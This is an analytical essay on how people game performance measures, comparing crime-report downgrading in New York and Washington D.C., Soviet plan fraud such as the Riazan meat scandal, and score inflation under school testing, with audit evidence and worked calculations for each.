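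Even so, they found that "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts although supervisors had checked each report before it became final. They thought the supervisors might not have checked properly or, "in the worst light", might have been "complicit in the downgrading". They did not determine which, and outsiders were even less able to. In 2005 Mark Pomerantz, who chaired the city's commission on police corruption, resigned after the department refused to show him its crime reports and the mayor declined to overrule it.

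### Was New York's fall in crime real?

By the NYPD's count, index crime fell by about 80 per cent from 1990 to the early 2010s. Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended CompStat in the institute's magazine, *City Journal*, arguing that the fall was far too large for relabelling to explain.

The criminologist Franklin Zimring checked the reported fall in crime against records that the police do not keep. He found that the health department's homicide count and insurers' records of stolen cars had dropped about as steeply as the police figures. These are good audit measures, and they rule out the idea that the police invented the whole decline. But homicide and car theft would also be the hardest crimes for a precinct to hide, because a killing leaves a body and a car owner needs a police report to claim insurance. Zimring's checks are therefore weaker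 evidence about crimes such as laptop thefts and bar fights.

Peter Moskos, a sociologist who once worked as a police officer in Baltimore, has pointed out that a constant error leaves the trend intact. (The economist Alec Nove called the same idea, applied to Soviet output, the law of "equal cheating".) If officers record a share k of the true number of crimes C, the change in recorded crime between two years is

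$$\frac{\text{recorded}_2}{\text{recorded}_1} = \frac{k_2}{k_1}\cdot\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

If k stays the same from year to year, it cancels out of the percentage change. A police force that always hides a fifth of its crimes will report too few crimes every year, but the percentage fall it reports will be correct.

The surveys suggest that k changed, because the last group of retired officers reported more manipulation than the earlier ones. But it would have had to change enormously to account for the whole decline. If recorded index crime in 1990 is set at 100, it had fallen to about 40 by the end of 2001 and to about 20 a decade or so later. If the share of index crimes that officers recorded as such had slipped from 95 to 85 per cent over this second period, which would be a scandal, true crime would still have fallen by 44 per cent, instead of the reported 50. Relabelling could explain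 the whole of that later fall only if officers had halved the share they recorded. Three-quarters of the total decline came before 2002, when retired officers reported little more manipulation than their predecessors had.

Some evidence points the other way. Eterno and colleagues cite city health statistics in which emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Visits for firearm assaults rose from 224 to 514. The firearm series probably missed most of the victims, because 224 gunshot visits in a year looks far too few for a city of eight million people that had several hundred murders a year. Better coding by hospitals could therefore have produced much of the increase. The assault figures are a reason to distrust the police count of assaults, but they don't show how wrong it was.

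A case in the 50th Precinct is just as hard to interpret. *Newsday* reported in 2004 that recorded crime there had fallen 26 per cent in three years, then risen 11 per cent in the ten weeks after the commander left. Subordinates said that he had reviewed some complaints two or three times to see whether they could be downgraded. His successor may have recorded crimes more honestly, or crime itself may have risen, as it can over a period as short as ten weeks. Neither explanation would mean that the whole 26 per cent fall was false.

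Most likely, crime in New York fell a great deal and officers in some precincts made the fall look bigger than it was. CompStat may well have contributed to both, although criminologists still disagree about how much credit the police deserve for the decline.

### Washington, D.C., 2025–2026

A more recent dispute, in Washington, D.C., has produced more official documents, but many came from people with a political stake in the findings. In August 2025 President Donald Trump declared a "crime emergency" in the city, took temporary control of its police and sent in the National Guard. He called the city's crime figures fake. They showed crime falling, which undercut his reason for intervening.

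The Metropolitan Police Department adopted elements of CompStat in 2002. Its daily public report covers nine categories of crime, so an offence that officers place in any other category does not appear in the figures most people see. House Republicans interviewed eight current and former district commanders about how crimes were classified. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), written by Republican staff, sets out the allegations without naming the witnesses.

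One commander said they had reported a shooting that hit nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon, a category that appears in the daily report. An executive assistant chief sent word back that it was "an endangerment with a firearm", which does not appear. Another commander, on taking over a district, noticed that burglaries had been recorded as unlawful entry and theft. In one case, a resident had come home to find the door open and the television gone from the wall.

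The commanders also described what they risked. Pamela Smith, chief for about two years, questioned them in person twice a week and by video on three other days. Her predecessors had held one meeting a week. Smith called one commander to the front after about 13 robberies in a day, and the commander later said, "I did feel like I did the robberies." According to a colleague, Smith told the same commander at a briefing that she would bring in somebody who could control the crime. Another commander agreed that people feared being transferred if their numbers went up. Smith resigned in December 2025 and denies any wrongdoing.

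Five days after the Republican report, the committee's Democratic staff replied with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2025), which quotes the same eight people. One commander says of pressure to make offences look less serious, "I haven't experienced that". Another points out that a commander who hides crimes will lose officers to other districts. Several explain that classifications change routinely as witnesses come forward or video turns up. One says that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would previously have counted as unlawful discharge, a lesser offence, so the new category had made the charge more serious.

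Both sets of quotations could be accurate, because crime can fall while senior officers make the reported figures fall further. The commander who objected to the reclassified shooting also testified that crime was down from 2023, and added, "I've lived that." The Republicans had not released the full transcripts when the Democrats replied, so the public could not judge how fairly either side had chosen its extracts.

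The US Attorney for the city, Jeanine Pirro, ran a separate investigation. AP reported that her office found the department had misclassified a significant number of reports, which made crime appear lower. The Democratic staff cite a leaked draft of her office's memorandum that found only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm and ten misclassified aggravated assaults. The ten assaults should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon, but none of the six endangerment cases should have been. Those counts weaken the claim about shootings but do not rule out a larger number of errors in other categories. Neither Pirro nor the committee found grounds to charge anyone with a crime.

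After its own investigation, the department placed 13 officers on leave in May 2026 and moved to dismiss them, as Lybrand (2026) reported in *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*. The interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, would not say what investigators had found, and said that some of the 13 had already been on leave over other matters. NOTUS reporters saw a copy of the 554-page internal report. According to their article, *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, the report accuses several officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. It also says that Smith's treatment of her staff had a "drastic and negative effect", but it does not find that she personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime.

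These remain accusations. Police1's *Multiple D.C. police leaders face termination amid crime data probe, report says* notes that a former district commander facing dismissal denies wrongdoing. A lawyer for another officer says that people are being investigated for the ordinary practice of revising reports. In late July 2026, 11 of the 13 were still on leave and the other two had left the force.

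On 28 July 2026 the D.C. Office of the Inspector General published *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, the most thorough account of how false figures could have got through. It describes a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls between 2015 and 2025. The department had once had a unit outside the patrol chain of command that compared each report's category with the officer's description of events and could send the report back. The department disbanded the unit around 2013 and never replaced it.

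After that, authorised users could change the category of an approved report without a second approval and without notifying the officer who wrote it. The computer system logged these edits, but no unit routinely read the logs. The division responsible for finding internal risks had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting. These weaknesses began about ten years before Smith became chief, so any pressure she applied came after the system had lost its main check.

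The inspector general did not report fraud, but his staff did not test whether past figures were accurate, so his findings do not rule it out. Some of the people they interviewed described supervisors who influenced classifications to fit "anticipated or desired crime trends".

### What the fall in homicides shows

Homicide would be the hardest crime for officers to relabel. They cannot ask the victim to come to the station another day or value the loss below the felony threshold, and a medical examiner, who does not answer to the precinct, determines the cause of death. SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* gives the Justice Department's count of homicides in Washington as 274 in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025.

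Even this count depends partly on definitions. For 2025, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General gives 126 homicides from the police department's public system and 116 from the FBI's, and accepts both as correct. The FBI uses its own definitions of offences and dates a crime by when it happened, while the department dates it by when it was reported. By either count, killings in Washington fell by more than half in two years. Most of that fall had happened by the end of 2024, before the federal intervention, so Trump was wrong if he meant that killings were rising.

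The fall in homicides is harder to interpret as evidence about other crimes. Homicides fell by about 32 per cent in each of the two years, and the department's published figures had shown violent crime falling by nearly a third. The match is reassuring, because a force that had invented its decline in robbery and assault would have needed some luck to match the fall in homicides. But the homicide count is too small to reveal moderate downgrading of other crimes. If killings occur independently of one another, chance could produce a drop from 187 to 128 whether the underlying risk had fallen by 20 per cent or by 40. If violent crime had really fallen by 25 per cent and officials had hidden 9 per cent of what remained, the published fall would have been 32 per cent, and the homicide count could not have exposed the difference.

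Homicide figures are even less useful for judging burglary or theft figures, because those crimes have different causes and offenders. To check those figures, someone has to compare calls to the police with the reports officers write afterwards, as inspectors in England have done. In August 2025, a Washington police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under a single number, apparently thinking they concerned one event. They were three separate burglaries, and the police recorded them correctly only because the dispatcher asked for clarification.

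The inspector general recommended that a new review unit compare calls with reports. The police department accepted his five main recommendations, except for this part of one. It said that operators do not classify crimes under the city's criminal code and that officers often learn more at the scene. He replied that he did not regard every difference as an error, and asked the department to reconsider because a unit that reads only finished reports will miss crimes that officers never wrote up.

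## Reporting output that did not exist: Soviet plan fulfilment

When a New York precinct left a theft out of its figures, the victim was often the only person outside the police who could notice. A Soviet factory that reported goods it had not made ran a bigger risk of being caught, because another enterprise was waiting for the goods. Soviet managers still did this so often that the fictitious output had a widely known name, pripiski, or "add-ons". Researchers have since learned from the archives how managers got away with it.

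### From the Politburo to the factory

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities for the whole economy. Planners turned these into output quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. An industrial quota was usually a sum in rubles at fixed prices, while quotas for food and timber were weights or volumes. Officials judged almost everyone below them by the ratio of output to plan, with a target of 100 per cent.

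A director whose factory finished the month at 99 per cent of its plan lost his bonus. The bonus was usually worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 per cent, according to interviews with emigrants reported by the economic historian Mark Harrison in *Forging Success* (2010). His management team shared in the gains from meeting the plan, so they had reason to help him. If he kept missing it, he could expect reprimands, a transfer and lasting damage to his career.

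In market economies too, false accounting seems to be more common where rewards for results are large. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6 per cent of firms that gave senior executives no performance pay had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 per cent of firms where performance pay made up more than half of senior executives' total pay. The two groups may have differed in other ways, including how hard they looked for fraud.

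### Why a director avoided beating the plan by much

The ratchet effect gave a director who could easily produce 125 per cent of his quota good reason to hold back, because planners used current performance to set future targets. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this practice "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

Take a director who earns one ruble for each unit above the plan. Planners set the next target at the old one plus a fraction λ of any excess, and the director values a ruble next year at δ rubles today. He produces one extra unit this year and then returns to his usual output. He earns a ruble now, but next year's target is higher by λ, which costs him λ rubles. Because he then does less well against his target, planners ease it slightly the following year, when λ(1−λ) of the increase remains. The year after that, λ(1−λ)²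 remains, and so on. Of his original ruble he keeps

$$1-\lambda\delta-\lambda(1-\lambda)\delta^2-\lambda(1-\lambda)^2\delta^3-\dots=\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta(1-\lambda)}$$

If a director values next year's bonus at 0.9 of this year's (δ = 0.9) and planners add half of any excess to the next target (λ = 0.5), he keeps about 18 per cent of the bonus for an extra unit of output. If planners add only a tenth, he keeps 53 per cent. A director who knows he will have another job by next year keeps all of it, because his successor will inherit the higher target. The formula assumes that planners lower targets as readily as they raise them. If they only ever raised them, the extra unit would cost the first director 3.5 rubles more than he gained.

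The formula leaves out the bonus for reaching 100 per cent, which gave directors a strong reason to reach the target but only a weak one to go far beyond it. Bevan and Hood quote Alec Nove's summary: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Even directors who lied seem to have followed this advice. The files give the manager's claimed level of fulfilment in 16 of Harrison's fraud cases, and the median was 100.9 per cent. Fictitious output would have raised the next target just as real output did.

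The ratchet effect depends partly on whether people can go elsewhere. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments. These effects almost disappeared when firms or workers had to compete. A Soviet director could sometimes move to another ministry, but every ministry belonged to the same state.

Managers also neglected work that the plan did not reward, as the multitask model predicts. In 1956 the leaders of Riazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, promised to more than double their meat deliveries within the year. By the official figures they succeeded, but milk production unexpectedly fell, according to Gorlizki's *Scandal in Riazan* (2013). The next year they turned back to milk, and meat grew more slowly. Some Riazan officials were padding their milk figures at the time, so milk production may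 have fallen further than reported.

Deadlines also distorted the timing of work. In the industrial city of Cheliabinsk, builders completed more than half of the 1960 construction plan in December by the official count, but many of the buildings were not actually finished. The same December rush had happened in the two previous years.

### Four ways to cover a shortfall

Harrison draws on two sets of secret records. The first consists of court summaries from trials that followed a July 1946 government decree against pripiski. Courts held 160 of these trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and the republics sent Moscow summaries of 59, covering 163 defendants. The second set comes from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Its files contain 101 alleged cases of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962. Investigators upheld 88 of them, involving 454 people.

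Where the records give the size of a fraud, it averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials (10 cases) and 22 per cent in the party investigations (29 cases). Both samples are small and include only frauds that somebody caught and thought worth writing up. Former Soviet officials told researchers that small falsifications were common and large ones rare. Harrison estimates that petty frauds outnumbered the recorded ones by a hundred to one or more, but this is little more than an informed guess because it rests partly on surveys of misconduct among scientists.

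The safest way to cover a shortfall was to use hidden reserves, which Harrison calls self-insurance. In 1952 a textile factory near Vladimir met its output plan with equipment it was not supposed to have. The output was real, but the factory also had a productivity target, which it met by leaving the extra equipment out of the calculation. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan similarly overstated its yields by not declaring some of its land. Neither needed help from outsiders, and frauds of this type were discovered only when an insider reported the manager for something else.

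A manager without reserves could count output from the following month towards the current one. On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk told Moscow that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not finish the August quota until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's quota to make. The regional party secretary knew this and told the director to finish by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent fulfilment, although it did not complete the quota until the 15th. It then had to report no output for the first two weeks of October.

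The factory was therefore producing a full month's quota every month, but about two weeks late. As long as the delay did not grow, the fraud did not inflate reported output over the year. The fraud unravelled after the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble.

A manager who had no hope of catching up could report unfinished work as complete. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plastering, water, drainage and heating, and some had no roofs. The city had to spend 16 million rubles repairing housing added in 1958 and 11 million repairing housing added in 1959. In 1959 the city executive had also illegally cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the smaller plan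 properly, and shared out a bonus of a million rubles. The regional party defended those responsible, and the scandal became public only because residents protested.

Sellers and buyers committed the largest frauds together, nearly all of them in the countryside. In November 1960 the western Ukraine was 147,000 tons short of the 607,000 tons of potatoes it was supposed to send east. The Ukrainian government agreed to count potatoes that farms promised to deliver in spring. Officials in Ovruch district issued receipts for 2,000 tons, and the state buying office paid farms 340 rubles a ton for them. Any farm that failed to deliver would have to buy its potatoes back at 700 rubles a ton.

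In spring there were no potatoes. The farms had received 680,000 rubles and paid the buying office 1.4 million, a loss of 720,000 rubles. On paper, the farms had delivered their quota and the buying office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned profit, so both had met their plans. No potatoes had moved, and workers in the eastern Ukraine went hungry.

In another version of the joint venture, real goods passed through the state supply system twice. Late in 1958, officials in the district of Krasnyi Kholm faced a shortage of dairy products. They told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold this produce to the state at a loss. The operation yielded only a ton and a half towards a quota of 38.4 tons, which suggests how much officials would do to close a small gap.

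### Why the buyer and the boss had to agree

Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, explains why plan fraud needs accomplices with the example of a steel producer that owes 100 tons, delivers 70 and reports 100. This leaves the state purchaser and the factories waiting for the steel 30 tons short. Any of them could expose the fraud, so the producer has to keep them quiet.

Purchasers had reasons to cooperate. Because goods were scarce, they earned a favour from the supplier by signing for missing goods, and might get even worse treatment next time if they complained. If the goods were shoddy, they might be unable to prove it. In joint ventures like the one in Ovruch, the fraud also helped buyers fulfil their own plans.

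Local officials often had as much to lose as the manager. A regional party secretary answered for the region's factories and farms, so the secretary in Cheliabinsk was also responsible for a shortfall there. Of the 454 people accused in the party investigations Harrison studied, 92 (about 20 per cent) were officials from the local party, local government or ministries.

These superiors seldom went to court. They made up only 9 of the 163 defendants, less than 6 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of fraud involved, because the two sets of records cover different cases and the party files contain more of the large rural conspiracies that local officials organised. But a Soviet statistical official interviewed in 1989 described the same pattern, saying that the authorities concentrated on "petty targets" and pursued higher-ranking people less forcefully.

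Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months of the 1946–47 campaign, sending most of them to prison and sentencing four to death. In normal times a manager had much less to fear. Four out of five party investigations ended in a transfer or something milder, and Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and its penalty. Skilled managers were scarce, and their superiors often could not tell whether someone had broken the rules for himself or, as the phrase went, "for the good of the cause".

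### The Riazan affair

Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s, wanted the country to overtake the United States in meat production. In December 1958, the Riazan region's party conference agreed to deliver 75,000 tons of meat the following year, about 50 percent more than its quota of 51,000. Within days, an envoy from Moscow arrived with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to double the pledge to 150,000. Aleksei Larionov, the region's party chief, accepted. The national newspaper *Pravda* printed the pledge on its front page, and Khrushchev visited in February to praise it.

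By the autumn Riazan was running out of cattle. On 1 October it was about 25,000 tons short of the second of its three "plans". Over the next ten days it reported another 26,300 tons. Larionov set up a "meat commission" under his agriculture secretary, V. P. Zenin, which telephoned district leaders in the middle of the night. According to one regional official, it might call at 11 p.m. to demand 600 tons by 9 a.m. On 16 December Riazan announced that it had reached 150,000 tons.

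The figures that investigators later gave to the party leadership account for nearly all of this total.

| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Riazan's own production | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on other markets | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted but left on farms to fatten | 31,200 |
| Sales on paper, with no meat changing hands | 16,800 |

The purchases were legal, but they added nothing to the national supply. Buyers spent 237 million rubles in neighbouring regions and even in Moscow shops. Moscow had also allowed regions to count underweight cattle and deliver them later, but Riazan officials counted some animals twice and invented others. The paper sales were outright fraud. Shops and cooperatives sold meat back to farms, which submitted it to the state again as new. Gorlizki thinks the official figure for these sales is too low, which would fit the 2,500 tons missing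 from the table.

Several people tried to warn Moscow. In October 1959 the Russian republic's statistical administration sent two officials to investigate the 26,000 tons that had appeared in ten days. Zenin and Larionov complained to the officials' superior, who recalled them. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for the buying office in one district, wrote to Khrushchev and the party control commission. He described accountants rushing to the bank and back until every farm had fulfilled its plan, and asked, "Where is the meat?" The district's party chief called a meeting where 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate. The chief also collected more than 60 signatures against him, and Evtiukhin backed down.

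Larionov had meanwhile pledged 200,000 tons for 1960. As with the ratchet, each false success made his next promise harder to keep. He was drinking heavily and often missed work. Selling meat cheaply and buying it back at high prices had left the farms nearly 350 million rubles in debt. Many could no longer pay their workers, some of whom stopped turning up. In September 1960 Moscow moved to dismiss Larionov, and he killed himself on the 22nd.

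The party expelled five leading officials in the region, but nobody there faced prosecution. Investigations elsewhere led to the largest purge of regional party chiefs since Stalin's death, and in May 1961 a new decree made false accounting punishable by up to three years in prison. Khrushchev and his allies went on claiming that Riazan had fulfilled two of its three plans, although at least one member of the party's top leadership had said in a closed meeting that it had not. Khrushchev's colleagues cited Riazan against him when they removed him in 1964.

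The Kirov region competed with Riazan for the title of national meat champion, and its party chief, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, bullied his subordinates at least as much as Larionov did. Yet in 1959 Kirov reported less than 1,000 tons of paper sales. Gorlizki argues that Riazan had more because Larionov kept and promoted the same district leaders for years, so they trusted one another enough to break the law together. The five districts with the most paper sales, all run by his long-standing allies, accounted for 38 per cent of Riazan's total. Pcheliakov replaced 40 district party chiefs in two years, in a region with 42 districts. Few of his officials could count on a colleague to cover for them, and many wrote to Moscow to complain about him.

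The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two regions, and Kirov had not promised Khrushchev three plans in 1959. But in 1960 Pcheliakov made a wildly unrealistic pledge of 180,000 tons, and sales that existed only on paper in Kirov were still no more than 895 tons in the first half of that year. That makes Gorlizki's explanation more convincing.

Harrison argues that, given the pledge, fraud was not the worst result. Larionov could have met more of his target honestly by slaughtering more animals, but Riazan would have had fewer left to breed from. His subordinates had already warned him that handing over young cattle would destroy the region's reserves. The tons he invented did not have to come from the herd, so some of the gaming protected the region's ability to produce meat from the damage that meeting the target would have done.

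### Did managers cheat equally every year?

Nove proposed his law of "equal cheating" in 1956 to defend Soviet growth statistics. He saw no reason to think managers exaggerated more in one year than in another, so the exaggeration would not distort the growth rate, just as the trend in recorded crime stays accurate if police always hide the same share of crimes. Other economists were less confident, and Stephen Shenfield suggested in 1983 that managers would cheat more when plans became harder to fulfil.

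The party investigations that Harrison studied support Shenfield. The frauds came in three waves, one during the war, one in 1952 and the largest in 1960. Nearly all the wartime cases involved borrowing from later months, while joint ventures became widespread under Khrushchev. Harrison thinks that managers copied one another, and that years of steady growth had made both managers and planners less afraid of exposure. Others imitated Riazan, including the neighbouring region of Tula, whose case is the subject of *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»* (Kometchikov, 2022). Chinese officials had made similarly impossible claims about grain in 1958.

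A wave of recorded fraud could instead mean that investigators were looking harder. Harrison answers that a crackdown should turn up smaller cases, but in his data the average fraud was larger in years with more cases. The control commission also apologised in 1961 for paying too little attention to warnings about agriculture. However, Harrison dates cases by when the fraud happened, so a search in 1961 for large frauds from the previous year would also produce a peak of large frauds in 1960. With 88 cases over two decades, it is hard to say how much of the peak is due to such a search. *Current Problems of Soviet Agriculture*, a CIA report from the time, mentions "apparent widespread falsification" at several administrative levels.

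A change in the level of cheating distorts measured growth much more over a single year than over a decade. If fictitious output rises from 2 to 4 per cent of true output in one year, while true output grows by 5 per cent, reported growth is about 7 per cent. If the same rise in cheating takes ten years, with true output still growing by 5 per cent a year, reported growth averages 5.2 per cent a year. Harrison therefore concludes that plan fraud is unlikely to have caused errors in long-run growth rates, but could have distorted the figures for particular years by unknown amounts.

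### What limited the fraud, and what really grew

The threat of prison did little to limit fraud, since trials were rare. The need for real goods probably did more. Tank crews and steel users could not use goods that existed only on paper, and a manager who counted next month's output early had to make up the shortfall or count even more early the next time. A former ministry official told researchers that no serious person falsified reports, because "everyone is checking up all the time". He was exaggerating, but purchasers, auditors and resentful colleagues did make large lies dangerous. Potatoes and meat were easier to fake because the people who went without them were ordinary shoppers, who did not sign for deliveries or need the goods to meet a plan of their own.

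Large conspiracies also tended to expose themselves. Each new member was another person who might talk. A region could fill its quota for a year by buying meat from its neighbours, but each region that did so left less for the others, so they could not all do it at once.

Despite the false reporting, there is evidence that the Soviet economy grew rapidly. An official Soviet statement held by the CIA (1961) puts industrial growth over the first two years of the Seven-Year Plan at 22.1 per cent, against a planned 17. Soviet officials had an interest in making this claim, but later historians also find rapid growth. Artemov and Vodichev (2024), in *Economic Strategies in the "Khrushchev Decade"*, place the Soviet Union ahead of the United States and Britain in growth rates, and report more housing, more household appliances and better food. They also report a significant rise in life expectancy,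 which is useful evidence because factory bonuses did not depend on it.

It is unclear how much of this growth the targets caused. Artemov and Vodichev also list Germany and Japan among the fast growers, and West Germany and Japan grew fast without Soviet planning. The Soviet growth also did not last. Vinokurov and Gurjyanov (2025) estimate that from 1963 income per head fell persistently below its earlier trend, with a shortfall of about 12 per cent. They connect the break with the government's decision at the end of 1962 to abandon plans to give regional economic administrations more independence.

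## Teaching what is tested: school accountability

Nobody can measure what a pupil knows as directly as a Soviet buyer could weigh a delivery of potatoes. A test covers only a small part of a subject, but the people who judge a school care about the whole subject, so the school can mislead them even with true scores from a properly supervised test.

### How a test stands for a subject

*Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) illustrates the problem with mathematics for 13- and 14-year-olds. Test writers first decide what the subject includes, such as arithmetic, geometry, basic algebra and statistics. They then decide how much each part matters, and whether pupils need to know the quadratic formula. The list is far too long for a test of an hour or two, so they test a sample of it and use the score to estimate how well pupils know the rest. Pollsters similarly question a thousand voters to predict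 an election, and their method would fail if a candidate found out who those voters were and campaigned only among them.

Suppose a subject consists of 100 equally important skills, and its test always covers the same 20. Pupils at one school know 50 of the 100, including 10 of the 20 on the test, so their score of 50 per cent is accurate. The school then drills the 20 tested skills until its pupils know them all. Their score rises to 100 per cent, but they now know only 60 of the 100 skills. If the drilling took time from other lessons and left them without five skills they would otherwise have had, they know 55, so the score has risen by 50 points for a gain of five skills. Teaching ten new skills spread evenly over the whole subject would have done more good but raised the score by only 10 points.

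One remedy is to draw a fresh 20 skills at random every year, so that the pupils who know 60 skills would score about 60 per cent. But scores would then depend partly on luck. If all the pupils in a school know the same 50 skills, the standard deviation of their score from one draw to the next is about 10 points, as large as the real improvement the test is supposed to detect. Test writers therefore keep each year's test similar to the last. Neal (2013) argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that the features that make scores reliable also let teachers coach pupils for the test. He suggests using one set of tests to measure pupils and another to judge teachers.

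A test can also pass every check before it is introduced and fail afterwards. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test specialists, endorses the argument that evidence of a test's accuracy gathered when the stakes are low is inadequate once schools are held accountable for the scores.

### Five ways to raise a score

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies the ways schools prepare for tests by their likely effect on what the scores mean. A school that teaches for more hours, or teaches better in the same hours, should produce gains that also appear on other tests of the subject.

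Reallocation is harder to judge. A school may take time from history, which carries no reward, and give it to mathematics. Campbell's worry about distorted work applies here, but the mathematics score can still be accurate. A school may also drop the parts of mathematics that are seldom tested. This inflates the score if people read it as a measure of the whole subject, but it may still be an improvement if the dropped topics mattered less than the ones that replaced them.

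Coaching on item formats teaches pupils features of the questions that have little to do with the subject. If every question about area shows a rectangle with two sides labelled, pupils can learn to multiply the two numbers they see without learning what area is. According to American Educator's *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability* (2017), the problems American pupils are given in mathematics classes often come from earlier tests. Cheating, such as altering answer sheets, raises scores without any teaching.

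A superintendent who sees the average score rise by ten points cannot tell which of these produced it. To find out, researchers compare the result with an audit measure, usually a test that schools had no reason to prepare for.

### The district that changed its test

Interest in such comparisons grew in the 1980s, after a doctor, John Cannell, discovered that every American state using nationally standardised tests claimed to be above the national average. This was possible, although *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (Phelps, 2017) calls it a mathematical impossibility. Publishers had calculated the "average" from pupils tested some years earlier, and pupils everywhere could have improved since. But a 1990 follow-up study by Linn, Graue and Sanders found that independent results did not support all the gains.

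Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, examined third-graders, aged eight or nine, in a large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and switched in 1987 to a similar one from a different series. Both gave scores in school years and months, so 3.7 was the national midpoint for a third-grader in spring. The median school scored 4.25 in mathematics in the old test's last year and only 3.7 in the new test's first year. By 1990 the median had risen to 4.3, an apparent recovery.

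That year the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 of the district's schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the 1986 result. On more recent national norms this was 3.7, six months below the score on the new test, so scores had recovered only on the test the district was using.

The 1986 score may have been inflated too, because the district had presumably prepared pupils for the old test while that test counted. The fall since 1986 therefore does not necessarily mean that pupils knew less mathematics.

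The result was similar when the same pupils took both tests. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one. To check whether pupils had simply not tried on the old test because it didn't count, the researchers gave about 135 pupils from other schools in the district a second version of the new test, with different questions and no consequences. Their median results were within two percentile points of their official ones, so low effort explains little of the 16-point gap.

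The same check makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation, since seeing the official questions in advance would not have helped pupils answer different ones. Cannell had blamed the suspicious state results on cheating by educators. Pupils in this district seem to have learned something broader than the answers to particular questions but narrower than mathematics.

The evidence for reading was weaker. The median pupil reached the same grade level on both tests and was only four percentile points lower on the old one. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that others cannot check the study because it identifies neither the district nor the tests. The researchers had promised anonymity because districts feared the political consequences of taking part, a fear that had led one district to withdraw weeks before testing.

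### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

Comparisons across whole states depend on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than an ordinary test. Schools have almost nothing to gain by preparing for it, because it publishes no results for individual pupils or schools.

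Researchers usually report these comparisons as effect sizes, meaning the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of pupils' scores. An average pupil would rise from the 50th percentile to about the 54th with an effect size of 0.1, and to about the 77th with one of 0.75.

Kentucky introduced a new state test in 1992, with rewards and sanctions for schools. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Koretz and Barron, examined how much of the improvement in scores was real. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about 0.75 standard deviations in two years, while Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did not rise. Mathematics scores rose on both tests over four years, but about four times as much on the state test.

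In 1995 a panel appointed by the state legislature, with Koretz as a member, concluded that the tests were not fit for their intended uses and that the gains were exaggerated. The outgoing education commissioner, Thomas Boysen, took "strong exception" to the finding about the gains (Education Week, 1995). But teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) gave much more credit for the initial gains to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge.

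Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average on NAEP did later rise, between 1994 and 1998, although some of the rise might have come from leaving out pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. So the early gains in reading were mostly inflation, but some real improvement may have followed. Kentucky's average reached about 228 in 2015, but NAEP's *2024 Reading State Snapshot Report* (2024) gives an average of 218 for 2024, the same as in 1998.

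Texas attracted more attention because of talk of a "Texas miracle". From 1994 it gave its state test in reading and mathematics in most grades. The results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations, and pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations from 1994 to 1998, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for black and Hispanic pupils, close to the improvement in the rest of the country.

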